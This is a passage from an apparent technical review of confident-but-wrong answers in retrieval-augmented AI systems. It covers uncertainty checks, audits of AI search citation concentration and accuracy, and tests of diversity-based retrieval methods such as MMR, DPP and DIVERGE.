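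Julka examined the retrieval logs to separate lock-in from such cases. The clearest evidence comes from a stress test that switched off the graph-based system's fallback searches and several other components. On the clinical questions, accuracy fell from 94.6% to 67%, and 48 of the 66 errors were silent. In all 48, the search had returned nothing usable every time. The wrong answers agreed with one another more closely than the right ones did, so the measure of spread had an AUROC of 0.23. An operator could catch these errors by checking the log for empty searches.

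With its normal settings, the graph-based system made 141 silent errors. The logs record the type of search for 89 of them but not for the other 52. None of the searches for those 89 errors came back empty. These errors could be cases of the wrong-material variant, but the searches may also have returned the right evidence.

A separate run on 221 HotpotQA FullWiki questions gives some support for the proposed mechanism. Among the 74 wrong answers, sampled answers varied less when the passages retrieved for different samples overlapped more (correlation −0.24). The correlation is weak and does not show that repeated retrieval caused the agreement.

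### Checking the passages and the graph

Julka tested two further checks that do not depend on agreement. The evidence check compares the answer with each of the K retrieved passages. An automatic classifier decides whether a passage supports the answer, contradicts it or does neither. If S passages support it and C contradict it, the risk score is

½ · [1 − (S − C) / K].

The score is 0 if every passage supports the answer, 1 if every passage contradicts it, and 0.5 if no passage does either. In the Osireion case the score was 1, so this check would have detected the error.

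The graph check asks whether a path connects the entities in the question to those in the answer. Each answer entity e gets a support value

sₑ = 0.4^|Lₑ − L|,

where Lₑ is the number of links on the shortest path and L is the number the question should require. Support is 1 for a path of the expected length, 0.4 if the path is one link too long or too short, and 0 if there is no path. The risk score is 1 minus the average support, weighted by how closely the entities match words in the answer. The wrong answer about the Osireion scored 0.44, which counts as low risk, because the graph does connect the monument to Ramesses II.

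Both checks miss many errors. In the graph-based system's normal runs, the evidence check had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.64. On the clinical questions, 74% of answers received the neutral score of 0.5, because no passage clearly supported or contradicted them. A language model prompted as a biomedical expert gave slightly better scores on PubMedQA but judged even more passages neutral.

The graph check reached an AUROC of 0.76 on the clinical questions, which Julka had used to tune it. On the other sets where it applied, its AUROC ranged from 0.38 to 0.68. It cannot assess yes/no answers, because they contain no entity to look up. It also ignores what the links mean. Asked for the paternal grandfather of Uskhal Khan, a Mongol ruler, the system named his father, and the graph check gave the answer the lowest possible risk.

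A wrong answer can pass every check. When asked which country skipped the 1991 Baltic Cup, the system answered Estonia instead of Belarus. All five samples agreed, the classifier labeled the passages as supporting the answer, and the graph connected the tournament to Estonia. Both risk scores were 0. The same would happen in the bridge example, because all five pages support 1931 and a graph built from them would link the bridge directly to that year. These checks compare an answer with the retrieved material, so they cannot detect errors in that material.

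### Accepting only answers that pass every check

Julka combined the checks into a rule that accepts an answer only if its spread is in the lower half for its question set and both risk scores are at most 0.5. The rule accepted 86 of 1,117 answers (7.7%), and 79 of those were right, a precision of 91.9% (95% confidence interval 84% to 96%). Accepting every answer would give a precision of 69.7%.

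Part of this gain comes from the mix of questions. The clinical set, where 94.6% of all answers were right, supplied 48 of the 86 accepted answers. If answers had been picked at random, with as many from each set as were accepted, the expected precision would have been about 81%. All 48 accepted clinical answers were right, but 48 clinical answers picked at random would all be right about 5% of the time. In the other sets, 31 of the 38 accepted answers (81.6%) were right, compared with 63% of all answers.

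The evidence and graph checks also flag correct answers too often to identify lock-in. At least one of the checks flagged 134 of the 141 silent errors (95%), but the counts for the combined rule imply that they also flagged at least 85% of all answers with low spread. Most answers that the rule rejects are therefore correct, and Julka recommends sending them to ordinary handling or human review instead of discarding them.

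The study is a single-author preprint covering one graph framework and one small model from 2024. The same model wrote the answers and judged whether they were right. A second judge, Llama-3.3-70B, agreed with 92% to 99% of its verdicts across runs and confirmed all 48 accepted clinical answers, but no medical expert checked those answers. It is well established that silent errors occur, but their frequency in larger current systems is unknown.

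### When more text lowers measured uncertainty

Retrieval can also increase agreement without improving the answers. *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) tested seven uncertainty measures with two older models, Mistral-7B and Llama2-chat. One measure roughly counts the distinct meanings among ten sampled answers. On a set of factual questions, its average fell from 4.18 without documents to 1.08 with deliberately irrelevant ones for Mistral-7B, and from 4.25 to 2.28 for Llama2-chat. When retrieval turned one of Llama2-chat's right answers into a wrong one, measured uncertainty usually fell.

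Their correction multiplies the uncertainty score by a factor that depends mainly on how well the retrieved text supports the answer. This improved AUROC in most of their tests, but the method assumes the retrieved text is true. Suppose the model answers 1913 without documents and 1931 after reading the five copies. With the published weights, full support for 1931 and none for 1913 would multiply the uncertainty by 0.3, making the wrong date look more certain. The factor would be 1.2 for an answer with no support in the text.

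Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, predict the chance of error from how useful each passage is for answering the question. They hypothesize that a model tends to be confident with useful passages and uncertain with unhelpful ones. A page that clearly states a false date breaks this pattern because it makes the model confident and wrong.

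*LODESTAR* (2026) describes the same problem in selection by entropy, which keeps the answer from the passage that leaves the model least uncertain, even if that passage is misleading. The paper proposes adding a trained instruction to the prompt. An early version included a warning about plausible but inaccurate details. The final version raised entropy by an average of 0.377 for the misleading passage that would otherwise have been selected, compared with 0.106 for the best supporting passage. This can help the system choose between rival answers, but not if every passage gives 1931.

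### Changing the query or the documents

Ordinary resampling leaves the evidence almost unchanged, so an alternative is to change the evidence on purpose. Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi (2025) do this in *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning*. Their method, R²C, alters individual steps in systems that alternate between searching and reasoning. A changed step can lead to a different query, which returns different passages and affects the next step, so disagreement among the final answers reflects uncertainty in both the search and the model. Julka suggests, but did not test, a more targeted check for cases where the answers agree but another check raises a warning. The system would hide the entity that dominated the search, such as Ramesses II, and answer again.

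In the formula above, perturbation raises the probability of sets of passages that the system would otherwise rarely retrieve. It can reveal an error only if some of those sets lead to a different answer. Suppose that rewording the question about the bridge gives the engineer's page a 20% chance of reaching the generator, and that the generator then answers 1913 half the time. Each run has a 10% chance of producing 1913, so the probability of seeing that date at least once is 41% in five runs and 88% in twenty. Perturbation is therefore a good test for one-sided ranking.

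A change to the search can reduce silent errors only if it affects the part that failed. In one experiment, Julka selected the final passages partly at random, which reduced their average overlap between samples from 0.67 to 0.29, but the number of silent errors stayed at 24. In all 24 cases the search had returned no passages, so there was nothing to vary.

If the engineer had never published, p(r | q, c) would favour 1931 for every set that contains a date, and reweighting those sets could not produce a consistent alternative. Rewording the question, drawing different passages or deleting some of the copies would leave the answer unchanged, and the agreement would look even more convincing than before because it had passed a harder test.

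Deleting every page that mentions the date would force the model to rely on what it learned in training. If it then gave a different year each time, that would show the answer depends on the documents, but the same would happen if the documents were right. If it still answered 1931, it might have learned the date in training from the same five pages. None of these studies tested perturbation on a collection that shares one error, so these conclusions follow from the formula, not from an experiment. *RAGStress* (2026) has the closest design because it corrupts the documents themselves, but it mainly measures accuracy, not agreement or confidence.

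A system needs information from outside the collection to detect an error that the whole collection shares. A second model can sometimes provide this. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer. A detector they trained on the internal states of both the original model and a second one had an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.93 on repeated errors. But they tested well-known facts and gave the models no documents. A second model is unlikely to have learned anything about a footbridge on Tarn Street, and if it receives the same five pages, it will probably answer 1931 too.

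## Audits of deployed systems and real document collections

Audits of commercial products test the systems people use, but outside auditors can rarely see every page a product retrieved, and they cannot rerun a query with different pages. They can therefore find that a product relies on few sources, or that it gives wrong answers, without establishing that one causes the other.

### Chatbots and same-day news

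Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots with web search for 14 days in February 2026. Each day, a language model wrote 25 multiple-choice questions from new articles for each of six BBC services: US and Canada (in English), Afrique (in French), Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. The 2,100 questions were about specific details, such as a figure, a place or the words of a quotation. Accuracy ranged from 69.0% for GPT-4o mini to 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. In a one-day check without answer options, average accuracy was 16 to 17 percentage points lower.

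Three language models then sorted the 1,497 errors by cause. In 38.8% of them, the search had not returned enough relevant material. In another 32.7%, the chatbot had answered from a page that was on the right topic but gave different details. Only 3.3% came from misreading the right source. These shares are approximate, because all three models agreed on the cause of only 54.5% of the errors.

The answer key came from a single BBC article, so an answer from another source could differ from it and still be correct for a different year or definition. Suzgun and colleagues mention a case in which the retrieved page gave crude oil imports but the question was about total imports.

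Turning search off for the US and Canada questions lowered accuracy by 31 to 46 points, which shows that the chatbots' accuracy depended heavily on retrieval. It does not show that narrow sourcing caused the errors, because nobody varied the number or independence of the sources while search was on.

On four days, the researchers changed one fact in each US and Canada question, for instance by attributing a figure to the wrong organisation. The accuracy of four chatbots fell from 88–96% to 19–70%, and GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time. Similarly, a user's wrong suggestion misled search agents in Xiao and Yu's experiment. Xiao and Yu logged every search, but the chatbot results cover only answers and written reasoning, so they don't show whether the false premise changed what the chatbots retrieved.

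### English sources for Hindi questions

All six chatbots did worst in Hindi, averaging 79.3% accuracy, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% in the other languages. In one example, a BBC Hindi article said that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant mariners, but the chatbot instead used an English-language source that gave 10% to 12%. Suzgun and colleagues report that similar substitutions recurred in the products of all four companies they tested, so a user who checked one chatbot against another could have received the same wrong figure twice.

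They attribute much of the gap to searches that return English pages for Hindi questions. English Wikipedia was the most cited website for these questions, with 3.1% of the citations, while the leading Hindi-language outlet, Aaj Tak, received 2.2%. These two small shares are weak evidence of the overall balance between English and Hindi sources.

Sending all the queries from servers in the United States may have widened the gap, since search engines there may favour English results. BBC Hindi also published more local, transport and education stories, which the chatbots handled poorly in every language. This mix of topics explains only part of the difference, because Hindi accuracy was also lower on education questions alone.

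The audit therefore documents wrong answers and, in individual cases, the kind of page that supplied the wrong detail. The evidence that English sources caused most of the Hindi gap is indirect. Repeating the Hindi questions with search restricted to Hindi pages would test that explanation.

### Answers that depend on whose document is retrieved

Researchers can establish the causal link when they control retrieval. Li, Padman and Krishnan (2026) did this in *Same Question, Different Source, Different Answer*, using 102 patient handbooks from 23 US transplant centres. They collected 1,115 patient questions, such as when it is safe to travel abroad after a heart transplant. The model Qwen3-32B answered each question from one handbook at a time, with instructions to use only that handbook and to say if it did not cover the topic.

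The same model then compared the answers in pairs. In 78.9% of the 5.7 million pairs, at least one handbook did not address the question. Among the rest, 75.4% of pairs were compatible but differed in detail, 7.1% gave the same advice, and 12.9% differed in a way that could change what a patient does. For example, one centre recommended exercise from six weeks after surgery and another from eight to twelve. Fewer than 0.1% of pairs contradicted each other outright.

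The boundary between compatible and different advice is uncertain. Two human annotators agreed on 73% of a sample of 200 pairs, and most of the model's errors were near that boundary. *When Documents Disagree* (2026), an earlier study by the same researchers, put the share of meaningful differences at 20.8%.

Only the handbook changed, so the experiment shows that the choice of source can change the answer. It does not show that any answer was wrong, since two centres may have good reasons to advise their own patients differently. The danger is that a patient receives another centre's rule without learning that it is local. The pipeline was a research system, so the study does not measure how often a hospital's own assistant makes this mistake.

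In historical research, the choice of documents can affect an answer's viewpoint even when the facts are not in dispute. Mahadeshwar, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Source Diversity for RAG in Historical Research*, asked three Qwen3 models ten questions about Napoleon, with and without historical documents in English, French and Dutch. Without documents, the answers took a similar, "flattened" perspective in all three languages. Retrieval made the perspectives more diverse, in ways that differed by language.

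Standard measures of text similarity largely missed these shifts. The researchers found them by analysing semantic frames, the kinds of situation that a text's words evoke. For example, two accounts of a campaign might give the same dates and places, but one might describe it as a conquest and the other as a liberation. The study, which used ten questions about one person, shows that documents can shift an answer's perspective, but it does not show which perspective is more accurate.

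### How concentrated AI search citations are

Several recent audits used the Gini index, which rises with concentration, to measure how AI search products distribute their citations. *Synthetic Sources?* covered 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) followed four commercial topics from January to March 2026. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2026) used 500 real search queries in Chinese and English.

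| Audit | Gini index |
|---|---|
| *Synthetic Sources?* | ChatGPT 0.65, Gemini 0.60, Perplexity 0.56, Copilot 0.49 |
| *Don't Measure Once* | Google AI Mode 0.78, Gemini 0.72, ChatGPT 0.68, Perplexity 0.67 |
| Li, Guan and colleagues | Baidu in Chinese 0.90, Google in Chinese 0.50, Google in English 0.46 |

Concentration values are not comparable between audits because they depend on which questions the researchers asked and how many. Even the order of the products can change, as ChatGPT's citations were more concentrated than Gemini's on public issues but less concentrated on commercial topics.

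The paper's overlap figures imply that Baidu's 410 Chinese answers referred to only 443 different websites, while Google's 487 referred to 2,843. Three of Baidu's most cited sites are its own services. The audit counts them separately, so Baidu would look even more concentrated if sites were grouped by owner.

However, one of the published figures can't be right as described. The paper reports that Baidu's top site receives 27.1% of all references, that each site counts at most once per answer, and that an answer has 15 sites on average. Under that rule, no site could receive more than one fifteenth of the references, or 6.7%. The counts probably include repeated references to the same site within an answer, in which case a typical Baidu answer draws on fewer than 15 sites.

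Only some audits compare AI search with ordinary search. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* found that AI search gave fewer websites per answer than ordinary search, but distributed them slightly more evenly overall. It also found that 37% of the websites in its data appeared only in AI search, and that 82% of Grok's responses and 38% of Gemini's cited no website.

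Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, compared Google's ordinary results with those of five AI systems on 4,706 queries. The five included AI Overviews, the generated summaries that Google places above its search results. On average, 53% of an overview's source websites were missing from Google's top ten results, and 27% from its top 100.

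The additional websites did not make the answers broader. Kirsten and colleagues listed the main concepts relevant to each query and measured how many appeared in the output. Ordinary search covered 78% of them on average, and the AI systems covered between 71% and 78%. The first five ordinary results were usually enough for high coverage. On the queries where the systems agreed least, ordinary search had a median coverage of 67%, compared with 55% for AI Overviews.

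Systems that use different websites can also give similar answers. Li, Guan and colleagues found that only about 3% of the websites in the combined Chinese results appeared on both Baidu and Google, partly because Baidu used so few, but answers to the same query were usually close in meaning. None of these measures shows whether the two systems found independent evidence or copies of one report.

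### One verdict from disagreeing results

A page of ordinary search results can show a reader that sources disagree. Kirsten and colleagues tested this with questions that call for yes, no or a mixed answer. All ten top results gave the same answer for only 16% of the questions. An AI system gives one answer per question, but 26% of the AI answers were mixed, which weakens the contrast. The researchers also judged each ordinary result from its title and extract, which may be too short to show a clear position.

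When the researchers repeated the questions five minutes later, with randomness set to a minimum where the system allowed it, between 9% and 27% of the verdicts changed. AI Overviews first answered that the Spanish province of Soria does not border Navarre, then answered twice that it does. Repeating a question can reveal errors like this, but not the silent errors described in the previous section. The researchers did not check whether the unchanged answers were correct.

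*If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations, found that the displayed sources also varied across repeated requests, so one response is only a single observation of a product's sourcing. *Ask Again* (2026) compared ranked lists from ChatGPT's repeated answers. Lists based on the same search query had an average similarity of 0.82 when they cited the same websites and 0.77 when they did not, on a scale where 1 means identical. This small difference is consistent with sources affecting answers, but it is only a correlation. Some questions may have both stable sources and stable answers.

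### Source quality and accuracy

In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) tested whether better sources are associated with better answers. In September 2026 they submitted 3,611 health questions to Google and compared each AI Overview with the top five ordinary results. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI test for which physicians listed what a good answer to each question should and should not contain.

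The overviews cited more sources than the five results used for comparison, but somewhat weaker ones. They relied more on commercial health publishers and less on academic and government sites, and the pages they cited scored lower on four of six credibility criteria, though the differences were small. The cited pages supported an estimated 57% of the statements that cited them, with a margin of error of about 12 points. For 2,065 of the questions, physicians had named at least one inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews for those questions made such a claim.

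The audit found weaker sourcing and wrong answers, but neither source quality nor support from the cited pages predicted the physicians' scores well. Those scores had a correlation of 0.10 with one credibility scale, −0.05 with another, and 0.01 with the share of supported statements. Overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them.

Agnoli and colleagues offer several explanations. The model may have answered mostly from its parametric knowledge, or added citations after writing the answer. The web pages may also be outdated or differ from medical consensus. The audit can't distinguish between these explanations, since that would require running the same model without retrieval.

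The study's accuracy measure may also have hidden a link between source credibility and accuracy. Of the accuracy points the overviews lost, 89% were for missing content and 11% for false statements, so a bad source that led to a false claim would have had little effect on the score. The credibility scales mostly record whether a page names its author, date and funding, which a page can do and still be wrong. Errors by the automatic classifier, which disagreed with human coders on 19% of statements, would weaken the correlation further.

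*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), an audit not limited to health, found by contrast that the websites cited in AI Overviews were more credible than those on the first page of results. It too found that the quality of the sources was largely unrelated to whether the cited pages supported the claims. The cited pages did not support 11% of the claims.

### Was there a better source to find?

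None of these results identifies a real case like the footbridge example, in which several pages repeat one original mistake. The closest is the merchant mariner case, where the audit identifies the English-language coverage that supplied the 10% to 12% figure but does not trace the figure to its origin. Several maritime websites may have copied it from one industry report, or they may have collected it separately.

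To show that a wrong answer has a single origin, an audit would need a record of the retrieved pages, independent evidence of the right answer, and the history of the claim across those pages. Citations alone are not enough. In one of Agnoli and colleagues' examples, an overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, although none of the cited pages gave that advice.

Even with a proven single origin, the system might not have chosen badly, because there may have been nothing better to retrieve. Researchers call a topic with little or no reliable material online a data void. The evidence on whether voids explain the errors differs between subjects:

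- **News.** Every question came from a published article, so a correct source existed. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet almost never cited the BBC but still answered 85.0% and 90.4% of the questions correctly, which means that the facts were usually available elsewhere. But failed searches were most common for village-level incidents and other local details, where there may have been few alternatives. The BBC also restricts automated access by AI companies, so a page can exist without being available to a chatbot.
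- **Transplants.** The average handbook did not address 74% of the questions put to it. When Li, Padman and Krishnan replaced a smaller model and weaker search with better ones, the rate of missing answers fell by 13.6 points. Some apparent gaps were therefore failures of the pipeline, but most remained.
- **General health advice.** Google's ordinary search offered alternatives, since the overviews left out 55.6% of the top five results, and those results were slightly more credible as a group.
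- **Niche topics.** *Navigating the Shift* (2026) found that AI search engines relied on concentrated, shared sources for little-known products and companies. This is what one would expect if few pages exist, but also if the engines select pages in similar ways.

*Synthetic Sources?* mentions the concern that AI search fills data voids with machine-written pages. It classified about 16% of the readable cited pages as AI-generated, but did not test whether better pages existed for the same questions. The share was 27.8% for Copilot and 7.3% for ChatGPT, although both received the same questions. A shortage of human-written pages can't easily explain this difference, so how each product selects pages probably matters too.

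A data void also makes it easier to plant false content, because a new page has few others to compete with. The same audit mentions companies that publish generated rankings that put their own brand first. Counting citations does not show whether a false page was planted or is an honest mistake.

### How readers use cited answers

The effect of a wrong answer also depends on whether the reader believes it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people to answer difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI model called Theta, whose responses the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT and Perplexity. They varied whether the answer was right, whether it included an explanation, and whether it included links to sources.

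Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. But when people saw sources, they also reported more confidence in their final answers and were less inclined to ask a follow-up question. Readers who still accept a wrong answer may therefore be surer of it and less likely to check further.

The benefit probably depends on what the sources contain. In a preliminary study with 16 people, Kim and colleagues observed that participants relied less on wrong answers when the sources contained helpful information. A careful reader who opens five links about the footbridge and finds the wrong date, 1931, in all of them has more reason than before to believe it. The experiment did not separately test sources that all repeat the same error.

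Checking can fail even when every source is accurate. Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators* that an answer built entirely from correct excerpts can leave a patient with a false impression. They found that systems answering queries about disputed diagnoses and the safety of medical procedures took facts out of context, omitted important sources and reinforced patients' misconceptions. For example, an answer might correctly quote a low overall complication rate for an operation but leave out a page on the much higher risk for people with the patient's condition.

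Their evidence is about the answers, so the effect on patients' beliefs is an inference. If they are right, an answer can be unsafe even when each sentence matches its source, because a patient who follows the links will find every quotation accurate and may never learn which page is missing.

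## Tests of retrieval methods that select more varied evidence

A search component normally scores each document separately and keeps the few with the highest scores. In the bridge example, five copies of one press release can therefore take all five places, while the engineer's page, ranked ninth, is left out. Other methods choose the documents as a set, so whether a page is selected also depends on which pages the system has already selected.

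Researchers have mostly tested whether these methods make answers more complete or more varied. The main trials did not measure whether the methods lead to fewer confident errors.

### Penalising similarity to earlier choices

The best-known method is maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which Carbonell and Goldstein proposed in 1998. It builds the set one document at a time:

1. Select the document most relevant to the question.
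2. Give every remaining document d the score λ · rel(d) − (1 − λ) · max sim(d, s). Here rel(d) is the document's relevance, and max sim(d, s) is its similarity to whichever selected document s it most resembles.
3. Add the document with the highest score, and repeat step 2 until the set is full.

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. At 1, the method returns the ordinary ranking.

Suppose the system has already selected document A, with a relevance of 0.90. Document B has a relevance of 0.88 but a similarity of 0.95 to A. Document C has a relevance of only 0.70, and its similarity to A is 0.20. With λ = 0.5, the scores are

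- B: 0.5 × 0.88 − 0.5 × 0.95 = −0.035
- C: 0.5 × 0.70 − 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.25

MMR therefore selects C, which scores 0.18 lower than B on relevance but differs more from A. It would select B only if λ were above about 0.81.

The calculation takes little compute because it uses embeddings the system already has. LangChain and LlamaIndex, two popular toolkits for building RAG systems, both offer MMR as a simple setting, but Brouillette and colleagues note that neither comes with guidance on when to turn it on.

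MMR measures variety by how much texts differ, which can be a poor guide to whether they have different origins. Suppose it has already selected A, one copy of the press release about the bridge. A reworded copy has a relevance of 0.80 and a similarity of 0.50 to A, while an independent report in similar words has a relevance of 0.85 and a similarity of 0.90. With relevance and similarity weighted equally, the reworded copy scores 0.15 and the independent report −0.025, so MMR selects the copy instead of the new evidence.

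Corrections are especially vulnerable to being dropped as redundant. "The footbridge opened in 1913" and "The footbridge opened in 1931" differ by two digits, so an embedding model may well score them as near-duplicates.

A result from Brouillette and colleagues suggests that selecting for variety can discard opposing evidence in practice. In ArguAna, a standard search test, the query is an argument and the only relevant document is its counter-argument. Ordinary ranking scored 38.3 out of 100 on a measure that rewards placing relevant documents near the top, while MMR scored 0.2. Brouillette and colleagues attribute this to the counter-argument lying right next to the query in embedding space, so that any method that pushes the selection away from the query discards it. This was a single run on an unusual task, but a correction to a popular mistake could be discarded for the same reason,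 because it is also an opposing claim in similar words.

### Scoring the whole set

A determinantal point process (DPP) scores a set of documents together. For documents with relevance sᵢ and pairwise similarity cᵢⱼ, one builds a table with the entries sᵢ · cᵢⱼ · sⱼ, and the score of a set is the determinant of its part of the table. For two documents, this is

s₁² · s₂² · (1 − c²).

In the example above, A and B together score 0.061, while A and C score 0.381. Two identical documents score 0. With larger sets, a DPP can also penalise a document that combines the content of several others, which MMR can miss because it compares each candidate with only one selected document. Checking every set would take too long, so systems usually add whichever document increases the determinant most at each step.

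Maxmin selection spreads the documents as far apart as possible and ignores the question while doing so. Brouillette and colleagues included it as a stress test. They also introduced a more cautious method, RNG-Score, which penalises a document mainly when another document is closer to the question and also close to the first one. If d(q, w) is the distance between question q and document w, the score is

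d(q, w) + Σ max(0, d(q, w) − d(v, w) + γ), summed over all documents v closer to q than w is.

Lower scores are better. The setting γ controls how strict the penalty is, and at either extreme the method returns the ordinary ranking. Choosing five documents from 100 took 0.23 milliseconds on average. The penalty doesn't apply to exact copies because neither is closer to the question than the other, but software can easily remove them beforehand.

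### A trial with and without duplicates

Brouillette and colleagues tested these methods on the 7,405 questions of HotpotQA, each of which requires two Wikipedia articles. Every method chose five passages from the same pool of roughly 100, so any difference between methods came from the selection. The model Qwen3.8-27B then answered each question from the five passages.

They ran the test on the original pools and on pools crowded with copies. They made each copy by shuffling the sentences of a passage. They took half the copies from passages the question required and kept the pool size constant. The table shows the original pools and the most crowded ones. "Found" is the share of the required articles in the pool that reached the final five, and "correct" is the share of answers that matched the answer key exactly.

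| Selection method | Found, original | Correct, original | Found, crowded | Correct, crowded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ranking | 78.7% | 50.8% | 52.6% | 41.7% |
| MMR, λ = 0.7 | 72.8% | 47.6% | 74.6% | 47.8% |
| DPP | 69.1% | 45.9% | 72.1% | Not tested |
| Maxmin | 45.7% | 36.0% | 50.6% | Not tested |
| RNG-Score, tuned to each pool | 79.0% | 50.9% | 65.2% | Not tested |

On the original pools, selecting documents that were more spread out produced less useful evidence. Maxmin raised the effective number of documents, measured by the Vendi score, from 3.1 to 3.9, but it retrieved far fewer of the required articles. The two articles required to answer a question usually lie close together in embedding space, so selecting documents that are farther apart replaces one of them with a less relevant article.

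Copies reversed the result because they took up places needed for the second article. MMR began to help once the share of near-identical pairs in the pool reached a threshold between 0.12% and 0.30%. That is about six to 15 of the 4,950 pairs in a pool of 100 passages, and five near-identical copies of one page make ten such pairs.

The crowded pools were a deliberate worst case. Brouillette and colleagues also tested a common source of duplication, the overlap between neighbouring chunks. When chunks overlapped by 75%, MMR retrieved 76.6% of the required articles on HotpotQA, compared with 75.0% for ordinary ranking. MMR's lead was much larger on MuSiQue, whose questions need two to four passages, at 85.0% compared with 73.2%. But on SciFact, where most questions have one relevant document, neither MMR nor RNG-Score made a significant difference at any level of injected copying.

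Improving relevance ranking helped more than adding variety. On the original HotpotQA pools, a reranker raised the share of required passages found from 74.8% to 89.6%. Applying MMR after the reranker lowered that share to 84.6%.

These findings may explain why earlier studies of diversification had conflicting results. Brouillette and colleagues argue that the studies reporting gains used pools with a lot of overlap, while those reporting none used pools with less overlap.

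These gains are all in completeness. The copies repeated passages from Wikipedia, and no pool contained a false claim that looked well supported because it had been copied. The researchers did not measure the model's confidence or test paraphrased copies, which are the main difficulty in the bridge example.

### Diversifying only when copies crowd the results

MMR helps with crowded pools but hurts results with clean ones, so a system could decide for each question whether to use it. Brouillette and colleagues propose calculating the Vendi score of the passages that ordinary ranking would select, and switching to MMR if the score is below the number of separate pieces of evidence the question requires. The check takes about 0.02 milliseconds.

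On the original HotpotQA pools, the rule switched to MMR for 0.7% of questions and found as many required articles as ordinary ranking. On the most crowded pools, it switched for 92.9% of questions and found 74.3% of the required articles, almost as many as MMR alone. The researchers took the number of required pieces from the answer key, but a deployed system would have to estimate it.

The rule would not help with the bridge, because it is based on the amount of evidence needed to answer a question, and checking the answer takes more. The bridge's opening year is a single fact, so the question requires one piece of evidence. A Vendi score is never below 1, so the system would keep the ordinary ranking even if all five passages were identical.

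An operator who wanted a second source could require a Vendi score of at least two. Near-identical copies would then trigger the switch, but thoroughly reworded copies can score well above two, in which case the rule would again have no effect.

A more elaborate rule would improve results little on clean pools. Brouillette and colleagues calculated that even a selector using the answer key to pick the best of the tested methods and settings for each question would improve on ordinary ranking for only 5.8% of the questions.

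### Searching for new viewpoints

A system can search several times with different queries instead of choosing differently from one list of results. In the simplest version, a language model rewrites the question in several ways and the system merges the results. This varies what the system searches for, but it requires extra model calls and searches.

In *DIVERGE*, Hu, Tandon and Arora (2026) tested whether more varied retrieval leads to more varied answers. They used 200 open-ended questions, half from real chatbot conversations and half about political and social issues. Four models each answered every question ten times. The researchers split the answers into individual claims and measured what share were distinct.

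With ordinary retrieval, the share ranged from 0.30 to 0.47, depending on the model and the question set. Reordering the results with MMR changed it by at most 0.03. Rewriting the query lowered it slightly in seven of the eight combinations. Retrieval usually made a model's answers less varied than they were without documents. A model can evidently receive varied documents and still write much the same answer.

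The system that Hu and colleagues propose therefore controls both the search and the writing:

1. It answers the question once with ordinary retrieval and summarises the viewpoints in the answer.
2. A language model names a viewpoint that the earlier answers have not covered and writes a search query for it.
3. The system searches the web and ranks the results with an extended form of MMR, which also penalises similarity to documents from earlier rounds.
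4. The model writes an answer from the new viewpoint and revises it so that it still addresses the original question.
5. The system stores the viewpoint and the documents, then returns to step 2 until it has ten answers.

The share of distinct claims rose to between 0.75 and 0.86. Another language model rated answer quality on a five-point scale. Quality was less than 2% lower on average than for answers written without retrieval. It fell by about 4% on the chatbot questions and hardly changed on the political and social ones. Ten answers cost about 17.5 cents in model use, compared with 7.4 cents for ordinary RAG, and took about half an hour with either method, mostly because of the web searches.

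#### False balance

The loop prompts for a new viewpoint in every round, whether or not a good one remains. This suits a question such as how to start a new hobby, which has many reasonable answers. But a question such as when a bridge opened has only one right answer, so if the first answer is right, any different answer must be wrong.

Forcing a system to retrieve more varied evidence can bring in irrelevant material or false claims. The evidence for the first problem is fairly direct. Hu and colleagues examined 30 of their system's low-quality answers and found that 40% partly strayed from what the user wanted and another 17% overemphasized side issues. In the HotpotQA trial, irrelevant passages made answers less accurate.

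There is less evidence about false claims. Hu and colleagues warn that seeking variety on medical or financial questions could expose users to inaccurate information, but they did not measure how often this happens. Their quality rating combines factual accuracy with evidence, consistency and relevance, so gains in the other three could partly hide a loss of accuracy.

False balance means presenting a poorly supported claim as if it had equal support. Suppose that ten people separately inspect the bridge's records, and each has a 70% chance of reporting the right year. Nine report 1913 and one reports 1931. The odds in favour of 1913 are (0.7/0.3)⁸, or nearly 900 to 1. If a system selects one report for each year to make its evidence more varied, the generator receives equal evidence for both years.

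The same selection would help in the original bridge example, where the five pages for 1931 are copies and the engineer's page is the only other source. Showing one page per answer can correct a distortion or create one, depending on how many independent origins each answer has. A method that compares only texts or viewpoints cannot distinguish the two cases.

### Covering every part of a question

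Coverage methods look for documents that together answer every subquestion, which is a narrower goal than that of viewpoint searches. Ju and colleagues compared several ways to do this on three collections of report-writing and summarisation tasks, with 19, 50 and 100 queries. The table shows the percentage of the required facts or subquestions that the top ten documents covered.

| Method | NeuCLIR | DUC04 | Multi-News |
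|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search | 55.4 | 58.4 | 51.8 |
| MMR, λ = 0.99 | 55.4 | 59.1 | 51.6 |
| Ten subquestions written by a model | 58.2 | 57.1 | 49.6 |
| Subquestions from the answer key | 65.6 | 76.6 | 67.9 |
| Search model trained for coverage | 66.9 | 62.7 | 59.0 |

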